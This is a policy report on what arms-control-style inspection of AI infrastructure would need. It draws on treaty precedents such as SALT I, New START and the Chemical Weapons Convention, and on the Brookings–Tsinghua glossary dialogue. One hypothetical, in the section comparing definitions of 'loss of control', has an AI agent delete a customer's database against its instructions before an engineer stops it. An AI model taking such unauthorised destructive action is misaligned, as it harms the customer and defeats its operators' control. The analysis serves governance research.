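# Agreeing on terms for the verification of AI infrastructure: what arms-control-style inspection would require

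## What is AI infrastructure, and what does verifying it involve?

AI infrastructure is the chips, networks, buildings and power supply on which developers train and run AI models. If governments agreed to limit some use of AI, each would want evidence that the others were keeping the agreement, and much of the research on how to get that evidence starts from the infrastructure. Verification is the arms-control word for gathering and judging such evidence. (Engineers use the same word for testing a product against its specification, which is a different activity.)

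As of December 2026, no inspection regime for AI infrastructure exists, and the official talks between the United States and China have not created one. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) draws lessons for AI from a database of 33 arms-control treaties, and treats both an AI treaty and its inspectorate as hypothetical.

### From chip to power supply

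Most AI computation runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) or custom chips such as Google's TPUs, which carry out many calculations at once. Manufacturers mount several of these chips in a server with ordinary processors and memory, then stack the servers in a cabinet called a rack. One common rack, Nvidia's NVL72 GB200, holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two metres tall and takes up about half a square metre of floor, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research organisation Epoch AI. A cluster is a set of chips linked by a network fast enough for them to work on one task. A data centre is the building or group of buildings that houses the chips, along with cooling equipment, backup generators and a connection to the grid or to its own power plant.

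These buildings are unusual in how much power they use. An NVL72 rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws 10. Air cannot carry that much heat away, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat. The developer of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, plans to reach 1.2 gigawatts there, compared with the roughly 1 gigawatt that the city of Seattle uses on average.

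Outsiders can already learn a good deal from this equipment. Epoch AI's analysts infer a site's power capacity by measuring its chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains. The whole facility typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as the computers inside it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the analysts then use permits and company disclosures to help estimate the site's computing capacity. By September 2026 they covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which left more than half of the world total off their list. In November they estimated the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI, a private group, did this without any state's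 intelligence satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images among several methods for monitoring future agreements.

Code and data can't be monitored in the same way as hardware. A trained model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it without removing the original or leaving anything for a camera to see. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues for starting with computing power because advanced AI needs huge amounts of it, it takes up physical space, suppliers can withhold it, and inspectors can measure it. Its production is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion,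 arguing that a physical asset is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms.

A satellite can find a data centre, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that determining how its operator uses it is much harder. Finding data centres by satellite also depends on developers needing large buildings. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to spread the training of a large model over many smaller data centres with little loss of efficiency. Epoch AI's best guess is that training in single large sites will stay the norm for about two years, because those sites are growing fast enough. If the pessimistic assumption comes true, inspectors would have to visit much smaller sites, and would first need a way to find them.

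### Training, inference and computing power

An AI model consists largely of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Inference means running the model without changing its parameters, as when somebody asks a chatbot a question. Most chips that can do inference can also do training, so an inspector can't tell from the hardware alone which one its owner is doing.

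FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the arithmetic operations performed in total. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip or a cluster can perform them. The two relate as distance does to speed, and people confuse them constantly. Epoch AI's figures show how they fit together. GPT-4 probably came out of a cluster of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Each of these performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which gives 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole cluster. Training xAI's later model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Divide the total by the rate, and the GPT-4 cluster would have needed a little over two years for Grok 4. The Abilene site, with an estimated 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, would need just under three days. (Both results assume that every chip runs at its full rated speed all the time, which real clusters do not manage.)

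An agreement could limit either FLOP or FLOP/s. A cap on FLOP applies to a piece of work, such as one training run, which inspectors would have to reconstruct from records or measurements. A cap on FLOP/s, or on the number of chips, applies to the hardware a party owns, which inspectors could check by looking at it.

### The verification cycle

UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, defines verification as gathering and analysing information in order to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. Monitoring is the part of this that obtains the information. In full, the cycle runs as follows:

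1. The parties agree a limit.
2. They define the items that the limit covers.
3. Each party declares what it holds and where.
4. The parties, or an international body, monitor and inspect.
5. They judge the findings.
6. They respond to any breach.

Baker and colleagues assume the same order for AI, with declarations first, then verification, then enforcement. They divide verification into confirming that the declared uses of computing power follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses.

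Suppose two states agree to hold no more than 100,000 "covered chips" each, but skip the second step. One of them then files a declaration that site X holds 20,000 covered chips.

Negotiators can agree to a limit on chips without defining its terms, but the official who declares how many chips a site holds must decide what to count. Suppose Site X is a hall of 278 NVL72 racks. Each rack contains 36 modules that Nvidia sells as "superchips", and each module joins two GPUs to one ordinary processor. The official could honestly declare about 10,000 chips by counting modules, 20,000 by counting GPUs, or 30,000 by counting every processor. The word "holds" is also ambiguous, since it may or may not include spare chips in crates, broken chips, or chips that a foreign customer rents. The official can file the declaration without settling these questions, but its number will have no fixed meaning,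 so the other state cannot compare it with its own.

The other state can start monitoring by checking the declaration from a distance. At 100 kilowatts each, 278 racks draw about 28 megawatts, and the factor of 1.3 brings the facility to about 36, enough for some 36,000 American homes. The cooling plant for a facility that size should be visible in satellite images, unlike the racks, which would cover about 140 square metres if pushed together, less than a tennis court. The check is rough, but it would expose a declaration that was wrong by a factor of five.

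*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that inspectors, once they arrive, might count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave the building. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone and wants an international agreement to prevent it. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper rates such visits as possible almost immediately with current technology.

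But an undefined word can stop an inspection at the gate. Suppose site X's operator runs a second hall 12 kilometres away on the same network. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, with 10 kilometres as a rule of thumb, and share an owner or operator, so the second hall would fall outside site X. Baker and colleagues count chips in many locations as a single cluster if one entity controls them, so the second hall would be in the same cluster as site X. Each definition suits its own purpose. Under UNIDIR's handbook, however, inspectors are expected to keep strictly to their mandate, and a mandate that reads "site X" gives them no agreed right to enter the second hall.

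The same thing can happen inside the first hall if nobody has defined which chips the treaty covers. Operators have reasons for secrecy unrelated to cheating. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) notes that states fear exposing weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear losing the ideas that keep them ahead of competitors. Arms-control treaties therefore use managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits, which may let the host hide equipment that is irrelevant to the treaty. Without that definition, the host could put a sheet over forty racks and call them irrelevant, and the inspectors would have no grounds to object.

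Suppose inspectors count 30,000 processors at a site whose owner declared 20,000. Either the owner hid 10,000 of them or the two sides counted different things, and the inspectors can't settle which by visiting again. Vague language in an agreement gives a party that cheats an excuse, and it also leaves an honest party open to accusation. A UN panel of government experts listed the precision of the language among the factors that determine whether anyone can detect a breach and assess it accurately (*Verification in all its aspects*, UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2008).

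The same problem makes it hard to choose a response. For a state that has misread its obligations, the panel recommends advice, encouragement and help. Deliberate breaches that threaten other parties' security may call for stronger measures, up to action by the UN Security Council. The parties to the invented agreement would have to choose between these responses without knowing whether the breach was deliberate. The two states could easily repair some of the damage by agreeing after the fact to count GPUs and file their declarations again, perhaps through a consultative commission, a standing body in which treaty parties settle such questions. The dispute over the locked second hall would be harder to resolve, because by then its owner would know exactly what it would give up under a wider definition.

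### Who negotiates the terms

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials who speak for their governments, and only these can produce an agreement that binds states. In track 1.5 talks, non-officials meet officials who attend in a private capacity and can therefore try out wording without committing anyone. Track 2 talks include no serving officials, only people such as academics, company researchers and retired diplomats. The label depends on the capacity in which people attend, not on their influence, so a meeting of former foreign ministers is track 2. A definition written at such a meeting has no force until governments adopt it, but it may save them months of drafting.

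Governments may not have to settle their terms before inspections begin, though the case of site X suggests they do. UNIDIR's handbook lists clear definitions among the keys to successful verification. It also records that negotiators who run out of time sometimes leave the details until after signature, which can make a treaty easier to conclude but may endanger its implementation. The pace of change in AI is a further reason to wait. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months and expect inspection procedures to need continuous revision, so a definition fixed at signature could be out of date before the first inspection.

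Some of the methods that a treaty would have to define do not work yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot currently verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for building verification into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Counting chips needs none of this technology, only agreement on what to count. So "covered chip", "computing power", "data centre", "training" and "verification measure" each need separate consideration, to establish which terms the parties must define before an inspector can start work and which they could leave open.

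## Did earlier arms-control treaties need agreed definitions before inspections began?

They mostly did, at least for the terms that declarations depended on. The treaties that allowed inspectors onto another state's territory came with long lists of definitions. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I without defining one of its central terms, but that agreement involved no on-site inspections. But negotiators have also left the meaning of some terms open and settled it years later, while inspections continued.

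Panda and James McKeon, who both work on nuclear weapons, call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)" in their essay *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026). They admire the technical work of the AI researchers they are addressing, but argue that even the best technical work can fail when somebody has to turn it into a diplomatic agreement and a lasting institution. They say the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political.

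They also criticise AI writers for confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, mainly by checking for missing nuclear material. In arms-control verification, states judge whether each other's conduct fits the limits they agreed, and there is no standard form. Verification under the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles was extremely intrusive, while the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works entirely from a distance. Each arms-control treaty limits its own set of objects, so each needs its own vocabulary. An agreement between rival states on AI infrastructure would be arms control in this sense, so its negotiators could not simply borrow the IAEA's terms.

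### Treaties with inspectors

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Its definitions are in Part One of an attached protocol, according to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* covers those definitions in about 20 pages, nearly as many as the 22 or so on the entire main text.

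According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, the treaty counts the actual warheads on deployed missiles but only one warhead for each deployed heavy bomber, however many the bomber can carry. For illustration, 50 deployed bombers that can each carry 16 nuclear weapons would count as 50 warheads rather than 800. The uncounted 750 equal nearly half of the treaty's 1,550 limit. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* objected that the treaty might not force either side to reduce its operationally deployed warheads at all.

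The objection is arithmetically correct, but the rule made inspection much simpler because inspectors only had to count aircraft. Heavy bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime, so an accurate count of loaded weapons would be close to zero. Counting the weapons each aircraft could carry would lead to disputes over the capacity of its bomb bay.

The parties also had to agree on definitions in two languages. In the US State Department's *Definitions Annex* to START I, the 1991 treaty that limited the same weapons before New START, each English term carries the number of its Russian counterpart. "Bomber" is term 8 in English and term 10 in Russian. An airplane counts as a bomber if any airplane of its type was built or converted to carry bombs or air-to-surface missiles. An inspector can recognise an airplane's type by looking at it, but can't see its history. The negotiators of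 SALT II (1979) had already treated missile launchers this way. In the text that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, once a party has developed and tested a launcher for intercontinental missiles, every launcher of that type counts as an intercontinental missile launcher.

Inspectors need a way to apply a definition as well as the definition itself. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Both governments knew which missile was banned, but inspectors still needed radiation detectors to tell the two apart by their neutrons, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) recounts. The article argues that AI verification has no comparable signal, because nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it will escalate a conflict. This is a good objection to verifying how a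 model will behave, but a much weaker one to counting chips or measuring electricity.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, had a problem closer to that of AI chips, because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. It bans any toxic chemical that a party intends for a prohibited purpose. Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the convention also gives them much narrower lists of chemicals, in three schedules graded by risk and by how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, and Schedule 3 includes chemicals such as phosgene that industry makes in bulk. States must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and routine inspections apply to sites that make more than 200 tonnes.

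The convention generally exempted mixtures with a "low concentration" of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical, without saying what counted as low. Inspectors began visiting chemical plants in 1997, but member states did not fix a limit of 30 per cent for Schedule 3 and part of Schedule 2 until 2000, and they agreed limits for the rest of Schedule 2 only in 2009. Until then, one state could require a company to declare a mixture that another state exempted.

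### What SALT I left undefined

The most useful counterexample is the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the part of SALT I that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Article II prohibited converting launchers for "light" intercontinental missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the Soviet delegation would not agree to a definition of "heavy". On the day of signature, the American delegation formally stated its regret and said it would treat as heavy any missile with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in operation on either side. The statement did not bind the Soviet Union, and it set no threshold for "significantly".

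The delegations did better on silos. They agreed that neither side would "significantly" increase the dimensions of its silos, and defined a significant increase as one of more than 10 to 15 per cent. Even with a number, the limit allowed very different increases in volume. Making a silo 15 per cent deeper increases its volume by 15 per cent, making it 15 per cent wider increases it by 32 per cent, and doing both increases it by 52 per cent. SALT II later limited the increase in volume itself to 32 per cent.

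With no agreed definition of "heavy," the Soviet Union replaced light missiles with the considerably larger SS-19, which American critics called a violation. SALT II later defined a heavy missile as one larger than the heaviest light missile already deployed. That missile was the SS-19, so the Soviet Union had in effect set the limit by building it. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that Soviet negotiators had deliberately left such terms vague to serve Soviet strategic interests. Heritage was not a neutral source, but the Soviet refusal in 1972 is at least consistent with its account.

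The agreement still took effect. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide things from them. The agreement did not require inspectors, or declarations of how many heavy missiles each base held. SALT I shows that states can sign an agreement and monitor it from a distance with a central term undefined, but it provides very little evidence about whether inspectors could have worked under it. An AI agreement that relied only on satellite images of data centres could probably also begin with loose terms, and would run the same risk that one side builds something the terms don't clearly cover.

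The SALT I parties also left the procedures for dismantling old launchers to a Standing Consultative Commission, whose working rules they had not yet written. They signed the procedures in July 1974, about two years after the agreement. The delay did no harm because neither party had to begin dismantling a launcher until the submarine that replaced it started sea trials.

### Disputes after signature

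In November 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Its definition of a battle tank specified a minimum weight of 16.5 tonnes and a gun of at least 75 millimetres. But the Soviet Union then claimed that roughly 3,700 of its tanks, armoured vehicles and guns did not count because they belonged to naval infantry and coastal defence units, and the negotiations had excluded naval forces.

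Moscow and the other signatories did not dispute that the equipment included tanks, which the treaty defined to the millimetre, but they read an exemption differently. The other signatories argued that the treaty counted equipment on land by its type, whichever service owned it. The United States held up ratification for about seven months, until Moscow agreed in June 1991 to make up for the disputed equipment with cuts elsewhere. Inspections under the treaty began in July 1992.

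New START also had a dispute, but it arose after inspections had begun. Launchers and bombers counted toward the treaty's limits until a party converted or eliminated them under the protocol's procedures. By 2018 the United States said it had met the limits. *The New START Treaty* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports Moscow's objection that Washington had wrongly excluded 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers as "converted". These made up most of an alleged excess of 101.

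Russia complained, but inspections continued until the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. In February 2023 Moscow suspended its participation, citing American violations. *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026) describes the treaty as a hollow shell from then until it expired in February 2026. The suspension came a year into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, so it makes little sense to blame the converted bombers for it. But when a commission never settles a dispute, any party can later use it as a grievance.

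### Agreed terms without an agreement

The effort to ban nuclear tests began with technical questions. At the Conference of Experts in Geneva in the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West agreed on the design of a network to detect tests, with up to 170 land stations and ten ships. Diplomats then began negotiating with much of the technical vocabulary already agreed, but they still failed to agree on a comprehensive ban.

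By early 1963, the main dispute in the test-ban talks was over how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave each side a chance to spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from seismologists. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and better drafting might have helped there, but it could not have settled the number of inspections. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive verification.

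Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, draws three warnings from this history. He applies them to an imagined agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run on covered chips that exceeds a set amount of computation.

He first warns that evidence of compliance comes from the same sources as the secrets that states and laboratories want to protect. To check whether a training run stayed below the threshold, an inspector might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. This information could also reveal how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process.

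The second warning is that better monitoring can make spying easier. A series of harmless-looking reports about chip use may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially to somebody who combines them with satellite images and hiring data. A rival may be able to infer more from the same reports using the AI systems of five years from now, so the inspected state has to guess how much they will eventually reveal.

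Finally, Daley says that what counts as "adequate" verification is settled politically. During the test-ban debates, a state could in principle have muffled an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how difficult such concealment would be and what would follow if it failed. Both sides could cite real science. Daley expects the same fight over the size of undeclared training run that inspectors must be able to detect, and over how to add up the parts of a run that a developer spreads across several firms or countries.

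He thinks the problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which makes the spying problem worse. To slow this cycle, he proposes channels that separate the compliance claim from all other information and let the inspected party check what inspectors collected. He calls this "filterability" and admits that nobody knows whether it can work against a hostile state.

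Daley's argument complicates the case for settling definitions first. A broad definition of a covered chip gives inspectors more assurance but also reveals more to them, so each side's preferred wording will depend partly on what it wants to hide. Officials who want no agreement can also stall negotiations by continuing to ask for more definitions.

### The glossary of the five nuclear-weapon states

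The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) once tried to agree on terms without negotiating any arms limit. *The “P5 Process” History and What to Expect in 2015* (Chandley, 2015) traces their regular talks to a 2008 speech by Des Browne, then the British defence secretary, who offered to host a conference of their nuclear laboratories on verifying disarmament. The five later set up a working group on a glossary to make their consultations more efficient, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *P5 Conferences* (2026).

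A committee of American and Chinese scientists published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms, and the US National Academies report that this led the five nuclear-weapon states (the P5) to write their own. China submitted the P5 glossary for all five in the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015 from the Permanent Mission of China* (2015), in time for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It covers the "key nuclear terms" used in their talks on nuclear weapons and disarmament. They filed a new edition, the United Nations' *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2021), as a working paper at the end of 2021.

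In a foreword to the European Leadership Network's *Overcoming disunity* (2020), Browne listed the common definitions among what the five nuclear-weapon states had achieved in a decade. That is fair as a diplomatic result, and the second edition suggests that the five thought the work worth continuing. But they have never negotiated a joint limit on their arsenals, so they have never had to use the definitions in a declaration, and no inspector has had to rely on them. Agreeing on a word is much easier when nobody has to destroy or reveal anything as a result. The US and China could agree on a glossary of AI terms just as easily and leave their most consequential disagreements unresolved.

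### When does a dispute over meaning block inspections?

These cases don't support a rule that every term must be settled before inspectors arrive. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of what the nuclear record implies for AI treaties, goes further the other way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends starting with an incomplete system, with authorities and precedents that let states close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. Panda and McKeon similarly advise against planning verification around the worst case. Negotiators who take this advice still need to know which gaps they can afford. The following test is an inference from the cases, not a rule taken from a treaty or from any of these writers. A dispute over meaning blocks inspections if all three of these things are true:

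1. The parties cannot write their declarations without settling it.
2. The rival readings give different verdicts on real facilities.
3. The parties cannot leave it to a consultative commission.

The first condition should require a number that the other side can compare with its own, because an official can always write down some number. Russia could make that comparison in the New START dispute. It knew that it objected to 56 launchers and 41 bombers, so it could recalculate the American total by its own rules. The Soviet claim about naval infantry was more serious because it removed whole units from the count before inspections had begun.

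The second condition excludes disagreements that make no difference to any actual site. If both readings classify every data centre in the two countries the same way, the negotiators can sign without choosing between them. They have to check this against actual sites, though, and the answer can change. BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* notes that hypersonic weapons that follow a non-ballistic path for most of their flight largely fell outside New START. By the time the treaty expired, Russia and China had both deployed such weapons.

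The third condition is the hardest to judge. A consultative commission normally needs every party's consent, so a party that gains from the confusion can withhold its consent and wait. Leaving a question to the commission works when the answer isn't needed yet, as with the dismantling of old launchers in 1972, or when the disputed cases are few and marginal, as with dilute chemical mixtures. It works badly when one side can keep building during the talks, as roughly happened with the SS-19.

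| Dispute | Prevents comparable declarations? | Changes real verdicts? | Unsuitable for a commission? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads per bomber, New START | Yes | Yes | Yes | Settled in the treaty |
| Naval infantry equipment, Conventional Forces in Europe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Settled before inspections began |
| "Low concentration", Chemical Weapons Convention | Only at the margin | Yes | No | Inspections began; settled in 2000 and 2009 |
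| "Converted" launchers, New START | No | Yes | No | Inspections continued; never settled |
| "Heavy" missile, SALT I | No declarations required | Yes | Yes | No inspections; settled in SALT II |

The table omits the dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections because it was about a number, not the meaning of a term. The dispute still blocked an agreement, and no definition would have resolved it.

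The test also gives different answers for the two problems at the invented site X. A commission could decide later what to count as a chip, since neither side has much reason to defend a particular unit. But the parties would have to settle whether the site includes the second hall before the first inspection, because the owner gains from the narrower definition and could otherwise keep inspectors out of the hall for as long as the commission failed to agree.

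## What have unofficial and semi-official expert dialogues produced?

Unofficial talks have produced glossaries, summaries and statements of principle, but apparently no agreed definition that an inspector of AI infrastructure could use. The most detailed work on terms comes from a dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since 2019 the two teams have worked through about three dozen terms, most of them about weapons, military command and the risks of AI. Only one term concerns the hardware that AI runs on, and the two sides' definitions of it describe different things.

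### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The idea for the dialogue came out of a July 2019 conference where CISS held a session on AI. In the Brookings webinar transcript *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, recalls that Brookings then approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister about holding talks. The first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, says that people in both capitals were already speaking of an AI arms race and had very few ways to ask what the other side intended. He thought a bilateral dialogue would be more productive than a global one because he believed useful nuclear norms had begun between two powers and then spread.

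The teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They meet in third countries, recently with 30 to 40 people attending, and met by video during the pandemic. The funding has come from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

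Some participants are well connected. Colin Kahl, who has led the American team, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, spoke at the twelfth round, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). Both had left government, so their presence does not make the dialogue track 1.5.

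Staff of military universities are harder to classify, because they work for their governments but took part as scholars. Two members of the Chinese glossary group teach at the National University of Defense Technology. On the American side, a researcher from the Pentagon's National Defense University helped chair the session on terms in Bali in 2024, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Both hosts describe the talks as track 2.

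Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on subjects such as how AI systems fail. Meserole considers those memos the most useful, because a military that thinks its rival is ignoring the dangers has a reason to cut corners itself. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote crisis scenarios in which nobody could tell whether the malfunctioning system was Chinese or American, so neither team had to defend it. In some exercises, Americans and Chinese played on the same side.

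### How the glossaries were made

The teams started a glossary because they could not be sure they meant the same thing by the same words. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they began with six terms, including lethality, unmanned systems and autonomous weapons systems. They compared the definitions their own governments' agencies had published, without seeking a shared definition of any term. In Bali that June, they went through 23 terms.

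Each side published its own list of AI terms in August 2024. Brookings (2024) took many of its definitions from American government documents, including the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, and warned that none of the definitions was official or authoritative. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) has 26 entries, and its sources include a People's Liberation Army dictionary, Chinese national standards and a working paper that China submitted to UN talks on autonomous weapons.

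The two glossaries share most of their headings, but their definitions often differ. In the START I annex, by contrast, the numbers beside the terms pointed to the same definition in the other language. The shared headings have led to some confusion. *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), a report in *China Daily*, calls the two lists a "shared glossary", and Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, spoke of a "common glossary" at the webinar.

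Xiao said the five nuclear-weapon states' glossary had encouraged her team because those states had reached a consensus on sensitive terms after ten years of difficult discussion. Those states wrote a single text, whereas the Brookings and CISS teams wrote separate definitions, which probably helps to explain how they could publish six months after discussing their first six terms. Separate definitions also let later negotiators see disagreements that a vague compromise could hide until an inspector arrives.

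In Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk, and each then wrote its own definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The nine terms the American side defined, which were added to the Brookings list that March, are catastrophic risk, existential risk, controllability, governability, intentional escalation, unintentional escalation, an out-of-control military crisis, strategic stability and dual-use technology.

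One of these shows that a precise number does not always make a definition workable. The American experts define a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. An event that permanently harmed 70 million people would meet the population threshold in the United States (68 million of about 340 million people) but not in China (280 million of about 1.4 billion). A duty to warn the other side of catastrophic risks would therefore cover different events in the two countries, even if both accepted the definition.

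The pace then slowed. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports that the Dubai round in November 2025 discussed "loss of control". Each side published a definition of the term that winter. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the teams were still clarifying it in Munich in February 2026. The Munich round also discussed the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, which became the subject of a set of Chinese essays by Lu, Xiao and colleagues, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026).

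### What the differences would mean in a negotiation

The American experts define loss of control as a context in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), written by the legal scholar Li Qiang, defines it as a case in which either the system fails to operate in line with the objectives people intended or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

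If the two governments agreed to report every loss of control within 24 hours, Chinese officials could end up accusing the Americans of hiding incidents that the Americans never thought they had to report. For example, a company's AI agent might delete a customer's database against its instructions before an engineer shuts it down a minute later. The company would have lost control under the Chinese definition, because the agent departed from its intended objective, but probably not under the American one, because the engineer could still stop the agent. Li also counts cases in which terrorists get weapons knowledge from a model, even though the model may be doing exactly what its user asked.

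The gap is at least as wide for autonomous weapons. The American list covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, including one that an operator can override. The Chinese list repeats the Chinese government's distinction between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and China proposes to prohibit only the unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, needs no human involvement throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human predictions.

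A drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch is an autonomous weapon on the American list, but China would not ban it. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, as the text suggests, the ban might not remove any weapons from either arsenal, because few armies would want a weapon they could not stop. Negotiators who agreed to "ban autonomous weapons" without comparing the lists could each believe the other side had accepted their terms.

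The entry on "transparency" is the most relevant to inspection. The American experts define it as the extent to which information about an AI system is available to individuals, including information about training data and how the developer trained the model. The Chinese experts also want people to understand how a system works and uses data, but they add that transparency must not harm national or stakeholder interests. If a treaty required transparency about training, a host could use that exception to refuse almost any question. This arrangement would resemble managed access without the agreed limits on what the host may hide. The United States would surely want some exception too, so the dispute would be over who decides when it applies.

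### Infrastructure terms in the glossaries

Neither team set out to define the terms of an inspection regime for data centres. The dialogue is about AI in national security, so it's reasonable that its members started with weapons and command. But negotiators who turned to the two lists for help with infrastructure would find the following:

| Term | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, or computing power | No entry | No entry |
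| Data centre | No entry | No entry |
| Cluster | Groups of robots that coordinate their actions | AI computing units under unified control; also swarm intelligence |
| Training | No entry; mentioned under machine learning and the AI lifecycle | No entry; mentioned under deep learning |
| Verification | No entry | No entry; mentioned as a step in engineering and in targeting |
| Inspection | No entry | No entry |

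Both lists have the heading "intelligent cluster/swarm systems". The Americans took it to mean robots, such as a group of drones that divide up a task. The Chinese experts also covered swarms, but first defined an "artificial intelligence cluster" as a collection of AI computing units (processors, modules or whole servers) under unified control. If each government had to declare its "intelligent clusters", an American official might list drones while a Chinese official listed data centres.

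The Chinese wording comes from a national standard that took effect in May 2023, so it has more official weight than a scholar's own definition. Chinese negotiators could propose it unchanged. It doesn't specify distance, network speed or a minimum size, so the definition depends entirely on "unified control", which could mean one owner or one piece of software that assigns jobs to the chips.

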